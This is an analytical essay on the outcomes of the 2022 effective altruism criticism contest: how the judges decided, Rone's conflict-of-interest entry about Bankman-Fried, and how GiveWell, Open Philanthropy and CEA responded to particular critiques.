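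Foundational criticism's share of the prize money depends mostly on whether one counts Gloor's entry. Without it, the share was at most about an eighth, unless one broadens the definition further. The last row uses Scott Alexander's standard, that criticism is hard to take when a particular person has to answer for it, and the panel did well by that standard.

These figures don't show that the panel was biased. Four of the 31 winners, or 13%, criticised EA in the commenter's sense. If about 13% of the eligible entries did too, the judges picked them at the same rate as other entries. Nobody seems to have published such a count for the losing entries, and making one would be difficult because some submissions were private.

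### What the judges said

Gavin Leech, who read 170 entries, thought most critics made the same points, some of which dated back to 2011. He suggested that EA might be ignoring its critics, that the critics might not be reading each other, or that there might be only a few natural objections to make. He thought the fairest objection from outsiders was that choosing between causes depends on fiddly philosophical questions, and that people in EA mostly don't act as if they know this.

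Leech was glad that academics were writing full papers about EA, but said almost all of those submitted addressed the movement as it was in about 2015, before its turn to longtermism. Some criticised a 2009 book by the philosopher Peter Singer and assumed that this amounted to criticising EA. He made an exception for a paper by Sundaram and colleagues, who knew the current movement well and held very different views. The panel similarly complained that Côté and Steuwer seemed to treat EA as if it were all global health and development. If Leech was right, some outside criticism lost because it was out of date. But insiders know the movement's latest version better, so this standard favours them.

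Leech also explained why the winners might seem too tame. He argued that a fundamental challenge doesn't move people when they read it. It shifts their attention slightly, and over about three years they change without remembering what started it. He blamed this more than the judges' weakness, though he admitted there was some of that too.

I would expect this to be true of some criticism, but it is an awkward defence of the contest.

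The judges had about a month to decide whether an entry had changed their minds, so criticism that takes three years to persuade people would have scored badly.

The leftist judge who largely agreed with Mowshowitz had doubted that the contest would attract thoughtful foundational critiques and was pleasantly surprised. This judge's favourites included Gloor, Nielsen and Alterman. They saw the biggest gap in what they called ideological critiques, those of EA as a movement and a way of life, and wanted better-informed socialist or anarchist criticism in terms that people in EA could appreciate. The most vocal online critics hadn't taken part, and the judge could see why: "Why make EA better if you think it should disappear?" This suggests that some of the missing criticism never reached the panel. Even so, the judge ended up more optimistic about the format than before.

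### The near misses

The organisers didn't publish the list of finalists, because they hadn't vetted the entries enough to highlight them. They encouraged panelists to mention their own favourites instead.

Two panelists picked "Bad Omens in Current Community Building", by someone who had come across EA and decided not to join. Leech said it fell just short of a prize and "was robbed". He took from it that general-purpose recruiting puts off some of the people EA most needs, and that groups shouldn't send out untrained recruiters with a conclusion written in advance. A reader commenting on the results said that no other post on community building had changed their mind as much.

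The leftist judge thought an entry on demographics and power in EA should have won at least $5,000. Its author examined how GiveWell chooses its "moral weights", the values it puts on benefits such as saving a life or raising an income, and recommended sharing such decisions more democratically. The same judge liked James Fodor's critique of AI takeover scenarios by Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and agreed that the scenarios the judge had seen moved too quickly and relied on subjective reasoning. The judge was assessing the scenarios available in 2022, when AI systems could do much less than they can now.

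Like the winning entries, these losing ones included both foundational criticism and work on narrower problems. "Bad Omens" offers practical advice and hardly attacks EA's basic aims, but it also lost.

### The entry about Bankman-Fried

Rone, a pseudonymous author with no affiliation to EA, published *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest* on 31 August 2022, the day before the deadline. It concerned Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fund was paying for the prizes.

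Rone argued that a movement that depends on a very rich donor has a reason to adopt views that suit the donor. Rone considered cryptocurrency a political project to replace existing monetary institutions, yet people in EA rarely discussed it critically. 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, had covered Bankman-Fried very favourably while the movement benefited from his donations. Rone added that an ethical or legal scandal around him would inevitably damage EA, so its members had a reason to protect his reputation and play down criticism, perhaps without noticing. Rone argued that forums and invitations to criticise were not enough to prevent this, and that EA should publicly identify such conflicts of interest and then work out how to reduce them.

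Rone also disclosed their own conflict of interest. They said that writing for a prize gave them an incentive not to antagonise the jury, which they believed came mainly from EA, and that they had tried to resist that incentive.

The entry won nothing. In November, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which couldn't repay them and went bankrupt. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The scandal in Rone's entry was a hypothetical in an argument about incentives, and Rone offered no evidence that FTX was misusing customers' money. One reader who searched for the entry after the news broke said that it "didn't forecast FTX fraud" but that events had made it much more important.

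In a comment under the results, a panelist had listed the entry among submissions worth highlighting. They were unsure about including it and disagreed with some of its claims, but thought it described an important risk of relying on a few donors. The comment doesn't mention the collapse and reads as though the panelist wrote it beforehand.

*EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, by ConcernedEAs, treats the entry as evidence that EA resists deep criticism. It also points to a Forum comment that gave reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, which readers downvoted heavily until the commenter deleted it. The commenter later explained that it was a harsher follow-up to a comment under the contest results, which had asked whether any of Bankman-Fried's wealth came from fees on scams and money laundering. The downvoting is better evidence of resistance than the entry's failure to win a prize,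 because the comment was specific and the reaction was visible. But the downvotes came from Forum users, so they are little evidence about the judges.

Defenders said that critics were judging with hindsight. One panelist noted that powerful investment firms with their own money at stake had also missed the problem. The panelist thought that members of the community had raised the relevant concerns, but that EA had no good way to act on them. MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) partly supports this view. He wrote that he had known of worries that people would misuse EA ideas to cause harm, but had thought them speculative and unlikely, and that he "was probably wrong". He had more reason than most to reflect, since he had once advised the young Bankman-Fried to earn a lot and give it away, as Carmichael (2023) recounts in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall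 of Samuel Bankman-Fried*.

There is no public evidence that Bankman-Fried, his fund or the source of the money influenced the judging. Rone's entry could have lost for ordinary reasons, since its recommendations were general and perhaps only two judges scored it. But Rone argued that a conflict of interest needs attention even if no one can show that it had an effect, and the contest had such a conflict. When the organisers announced the results, they mentioned the judges' conflict over Mowshowitz's entry but not the funder's connection to Rone's.

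Some people thought it was a mistake to expect the contest to catch something like FTX. One commenter argued after the collapse that such contests obviously can't expose a movement's real problems, and that at most they produce a clearer write-up of criticisms the movement already knows how to accept but hasn't acted on. Another asked whether anyone at any large EA organisation had been responsible for reading the entries and deciding what should change.

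## What the criticised organisations did afterwards

GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to EA, came closest to giving somebody that job. It publishes the spreadsheets it uses to compare charities. When a critic finds a mistake, staff can change a number and outsiders can see the result. Bates's two posts, Nolan's entry and the deworming critique all concerned those spreadsheets.

### Deworming

Deworming programmes give schoolchildren cheap drugs against parasitic worms. The case for them depends mostly on one trial in Kenya, whose follow-ups suggest that dewormed children earn more as adults. GiveWell assumed that this gain would stay the same for 40 years. In July 2022 McGuire, Dupret and Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute (HLI), pointed out that the gain shrank by about 12% a year in the trial's data. They calculated that accounting for this decline would cut the total economic benefit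 by 60%. Nearly all of the deworming charities GiveWell recommended would then fall below its bar for funding, which was ten times the value of giving poor people cash.

GiveWell already knew that the data pointed to a decline. Its staff had told HLI privately that they had strong reasons to expect a constant effect, and that they had discounted the trial's result by 87% because it looked implausibly large. McGuire and colleagues found this puzzling. If analysts correct one part of a model and then relax another to keep the total plausible, their prior beliefs determine nearly all of the result.

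Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, replied publicly that GiveWell hadn't given the decline enough weight, but that HLI had overstated it. HLI had taken the average of the results after 10, 15 and 20 years and made the benefit shrink from there, but a shrinking benefit must have started above that average. Cohen guessed that the right correction was 10–30%. If GiveWell had made that correction in 2019, it would have recommended $2–8 million less for deworming, out of $55 million. McGuire later added a note to the critique accepting this range.

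GiveWell lowered its estimate of deworming's value by about 10%. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Cohen credited HLI's criticism for the change and compared two readings of the trial. If the follow-ups are noisy measurements of a constant effect, then after GiveWell's discounts deworming raises income by about 1.4% for 40 years, which is worth 0.115 on GiveWell's scale. If the decline is real, the gain is about 1.6% after ten years and 1.3% after twenty, and keeps falling, which is worth 0.093. GiveWell weighted the two readings equally to get its new estimate of 0.104.

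Cohen acknowledged that the equal weights were a judgement call. Cohen had also looked quickly at ten studies of other childhood programmes and conditions. Three suggested shrinking effects, two suggested growing effects and five suggested a mixture. Someone from HLI commented that more research would probably give a different answer.

Miranda Kaplan, who handled communications at GiveWell, said its overall impression of deworming had moved by around 10%, but GiveWell couldn't yet say how this would affect its grants. Its estimates already ranged from 38 times the value of cash in Kenya to worse than nothing on one island in Zanzibar, so a 10% cut would rarely decide whether a programme got money. Since 10% is the bottom of Cohen's original range, the amount at stake since 2019 was probably nearer $2 million than $8 million. The loss from misdirecting that money was smaller still, because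 it did some good where it went.

In March 2024 GiveWell granted another $4.4 million for deworming in four countries, according to GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World*. It left out Lagos because it thought deworming was less cost-effective there, though not necessarily because of the decline over time. GiveWell had also taken four deworming programmes off its list of top charities in 2022. That seems a much bigger change, but Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* attributes it to general uncertainty about the evidence, so it may not have been a response to the critique.

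The contest probably didn't cause the deworming correction either. HLI was already working through GiveWell's top charities for its own research on happiness, and would presumably have published its findings anyway.

### The $25,000 review

Bates's posts owe more to the contest. He wrote them as entries, and before starting he asked on the Forum whether GiveWell's model was the best thing to criticise. He rebuilt the model and reported that it had few errors but a confusing layout. His main complaint was that GiveWell didn't systematically analyse uncertainty. It entered a single best guess for each quantity, whereas health economists routinely test how much changing the inputs changes the answer.

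GiveWell checked each of the alleged errors and concluded that they were either not errors or too minor to change a grant. For example, Bates had thought that GiveWell counted indirect malaria deaths for one charity but forgot them for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. GiveWell explained that it used a different kind of evidence for bed nets. Bates accepted this and said he had probably been "a bit over-harsh" in calling such things errors.

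Bates didn't concede every point. GiveWell's cash transfer model spread the benefits over a household of 4.7 people for ten years, but its deworming model allowed for children leaving home. He thought that either method was reasonable on its own, but that using both favoured cash.

He was also pleased that GiveWell had since standardised its treatment of malaria deaths. GiveWell might have done so without him, since it wrote in December 2022 that it had known for a while that its bed-net calculation was badly structured and had drafted a fix several months earlier.

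The criticism about uncertainty had a clearer effect, although several people had made it. GiveWell thanked Bates, Nolan and three others in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, and said their feedback had changed its position. It planned to give a low and a high estimate (the 25th and 75th percentiles) for the key numbers in each model. For some programmes, it would also run simulations to show how uncertain the final result was. In its example, the best guess was that a bed-net campaign in Uganda was 18 times as cost-effective as giving cash, with a range of 7 to 27.

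GiveWell turned down the most radical proposal, Noah Haber's, which was to rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile, instead of its best guess. Haber wanted to counter the optimizer's curse, in which an organisation that funds whatever has the highest estimate tends to pick programmes whose estimates are too high by luck. GiveWell answered that it already marked down weak evidence before putting it into the model, so a second penalty would overcorrect. It said it would keep using its best guess and didn't expect large shifts in its grants.

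In *Interactive replication of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model*, Ghenis cites Bates's work as one of the earlier reviews behind an online tool that lets anyone change GiveWell's assumptions and see the effect on the rankings.

### GiveWell's own contest

Cohen had promised prizes for further criticism when replying to HLI, and GiveWell opened its Change Our Mind Contest in September 2022. GiveWell's *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022) explained that work already submitted to the EA contest could qualify. The new contest was much narrower, since entrants had to propose a change that could materially affect GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates.

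GiveWell received 49 entries and awarded each a prize: two first prizes of $20,000, eight honourable mentions of $5,000 and 39 participation prizes of $500. It also gave HLI a separate $20,000, bringing the total to $119,500, almost exactly what the EA contest had paid for criticism of the whole movement. Three sets of authors won money from both contests.

| Authors | From the EA contest | From GiveWell |
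|---|---|---|
| Bates | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| McGuire, Dupret and Plant | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Nolan (with two co-authors in GiveWell's contest) | $1,000 | $5,000 |

GiveWell reversed the EA panel's ranking of Bates and HLI, partly because it was also rewarding HLI for inspiring its contest. But GiveWell also had to decide what to do about each criticism, and HLI's had already changed GiveWell's mind about a number that affected grants. The panel had praised Bates's work while noting that GiveWell's recommendations might not need to change.

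A GiveWell researcher read all 49 entries, split them into 100 suggestions and set up a dashboard to track which ones needed more work. GiveWell expected a first-prize entry on water chlorination to change its estimate for one programme by roughly 5–10%. It thought it might move some money between programmes because of the contest but was unlikely to add or remove a recommended charity.

GiveWell got much larger effects from criticising itself. In 2023 its staff red-teamed its four top charities and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025) estimates that in 2024 this led GiveWell to make about $37 million of grants it wouldn't otherwise have made, and not to make about $20 million of grants it otherwise would have. Most of the difference came from checking disease figures against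 more than one source. The two contests may have encouraged GiveWell to do this, but that is a guess.

### Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants

The largest sum under criticism was the $200 million that Open Philanthropy gave to criminal justice reform between 2013 and 2021. In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, Sempere (2022) argued that the money would have done more good in global health, and that the funder could have realised this sooner. He estimated that systemic reform cost between $1,300 and $290,000 for each extra year of healthy life, compared with $90 to $800 for the Against Malaria Foundation. Readers told him that his method of averaging was misleading, and within a week he added a corrected average for reform of about $8,000. This was far below his original $76,000 but still much higher than the foundation’s cost.

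Open Philanthropy had stopped running its criminal justice reform programme before Sempere published. In 2021 it turned the team into an independent organisation, Just Impact, with $50 million to start, and explained that global health work was considerably more cost-effective. It also described the move as an experiment in launching mature programmes on their own, and said that criminal justice reform was still important and underfunded. The programme's head had said in 2020 that Open Philanthropy rated the programme about a quarter as valuable as giving to GiveWell's top charities. Open Philanthropy had therefore already reached Sempere's main conclusion, though he estimated a much larger gap.

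Open Philanthropy took the criticism calmly. Its staff read Sempere's post before publication, and one commenter wrote that Aaron Gertler, who later joined the judging panel, had seen a less carefully worded draft and still recommended publishing it. This shows some openness, but of a kind that is easy once the decision has been made. Sempere also wanted Open Philanthropy to rebalance its spending regularly between causes, and to try red teams and prediction markets. There seems to be no public record that it adopted any of these ideas because of him.

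### CEA, Animal Charity Evaluators and the private entry

*Red Teaming CEA's Community Building Work*, an anonymous critique written for the contest, got a response before it was published. It went through CEA's projects one at a time and found that CEA had rarely evaluated them, especially in public, so problems lasted longer than necessary. CEA had publicly promised evaluations of several programmes but had not delivered them.

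CEA staff commented on drafts of the review, and its author thanked Max Dalton, who then ran CEA, for being open about the organisation's mistakes. In the days before publication, CEA added several of the problems to the mistakes page on its website. It later published a page explaining how it moderates and selects content, which Dalton said partly addressed another of the author's points. A co-founder of one failed project, EA Ventures, objected to the review's tone but agreed that he should have written up why the project closed.

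These are the clearest changes the contest itself produced, and all of them concern what CEA disclosed. The author mainly asked for regular public evaluations, but reports that Dalton thought these generally weren't worthwhile and that CEA was accountable to its board and funders ahead of the public. No evidence has turned up that CEA changed this policy because of the review.

An anonymous critic argued that Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends animal charities to donors, explained its recommendations poorly, underrated campaigns for animal welfare reforms and tried to do too many jobs at once. The critic wanted clearer wording on ACE's website and more original research. There is no known public follow-up linking a change at ACE to the critic's entry.

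Sempere sent his private entry directly to the organisation concerned, and the panel accepted his argument that secrecy would get a better result. The organisers encouraged him to report within 12 months on how the organisation had dealt with it, or to publish the original if its core claims remained unaddressed. That period ended around October 2023. No report or published version has turned up, so outsiders can't tell whether the organisation fixed the problem, Sempere dropped it, or the two sides settled it privately.

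### Foundational criticism

None of the broader entries has a comparable record of claim, reply and correction, partly because nobody is responsible for EA's assumptions the way GiveWell is responsible for its spreadsheet. If Gloor's view of population ethics had spread, some people would have given less weight to creating future lives, and perhaps moved their donations. But the same donors lived through the collapse of FTX and rapid progress in AI, and few would have recorded which of these changed their minds.

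Some judges reported changes in their own thinking. Leech named Étienne Fortier-Dubois's essay on aesthetics as one of the two entries that had most changed his mind. He had considered complaints about EA's poor aesthetics shallow, and he promised not to call the subject frivolous again, but he still didn't want to spend much money on it. The essay succeeded by the contest's opening question, which asked whether a piece had changed the judge's mind, but this change would not have been visible in EA's budgets.

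The visible record therefore favours narrow criticism of organisations that publish their reasoning. The organisers had noticed this, and warned readers not to conclude that the most criticised projects were the worst. GiveWell looks more responsive than ACE partly because it left much more evidence. Still, gaps in the record don't show that foundational change happened. Anyone who claims that the broad critiques changed EA needs examples, and good ones are hard to find.

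### What became of the contest

The organisers planned to contact every winner by 8 October 2022, about five weeks before FTX went bankrupt. There is no known public confirmation that all the winners received their money.

There doesn't seem to have been a second contest. A Forum user later asked whether there would be more prizes for red teaming, as they understood that the first contest had ended because FTX funded it. Leech had announced an "EA Bug Tracker" to keep valid criticisms visible and help show whether EA was ignoring them, but no evidence has turned up that it ever operated. GiveWell's dashboard had a similar purpose, but covered only one organisation.

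The closest successor was a 2023 contest in which Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 submissions, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The judges wanted the best challenges to their own position, and the winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. When a reader asked whether the funder was now less worried, Schukraft answered that the entries hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton". Mostly keeping its opinion was reasonable if the arguments were good but not good enough, though an outsider can't easily distinguish that from stubbornness.

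Other outside scrutiny has continued without a contest. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* assesses the organisations that recommend charities and lists HLI's work on deworming among its achievements. No later contest up to 2026 seems to have invited criticism of EA as a whole.

### Second thoughts about criticism

Vaintrob, who had led the contest, later wrote a short Forum post about the costs of criticism. She thought that people who try to do things get too little appreciation, and that the stress of public criticism discourages them from taking visible roles. She also thought that some criticism isn't worth answering, and that some critics dislike a project for reasons they don't state.

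Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, went further and wrote that EA and similar communities "sanctify criticism", so that critics are safe while the people doing the work get punished. She argued that answering a critic feels urgent and looks virtuous, but nobody counts what the person would otherwise have done with the time. She wanted people in EA to judge criticism as they judge charities, by its expected results, and to have the courage to ignore some of it.

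GiveWell's experience suggests that criticism can pass this test, but GiveWell had staff to sort through the suggestions and a model to add them to, and a volunteer running a small project has neither.

One commenter replied to Elmore that it depends on who is being criticised. The commenter thought EA had been far too trusting of its leaders and funders, and far too hard on ordinary people trying to do a good job. Like ConcernedEAs, the commenter pointed to the risk of criticising a funder one depends on, and thought that criticism of the powerful was still scarce. The commenter had applied for a grant from the FTX Future Fund while FTX was running a huge fraud, and had to answer questions about very unlikely ways the project might do harm.
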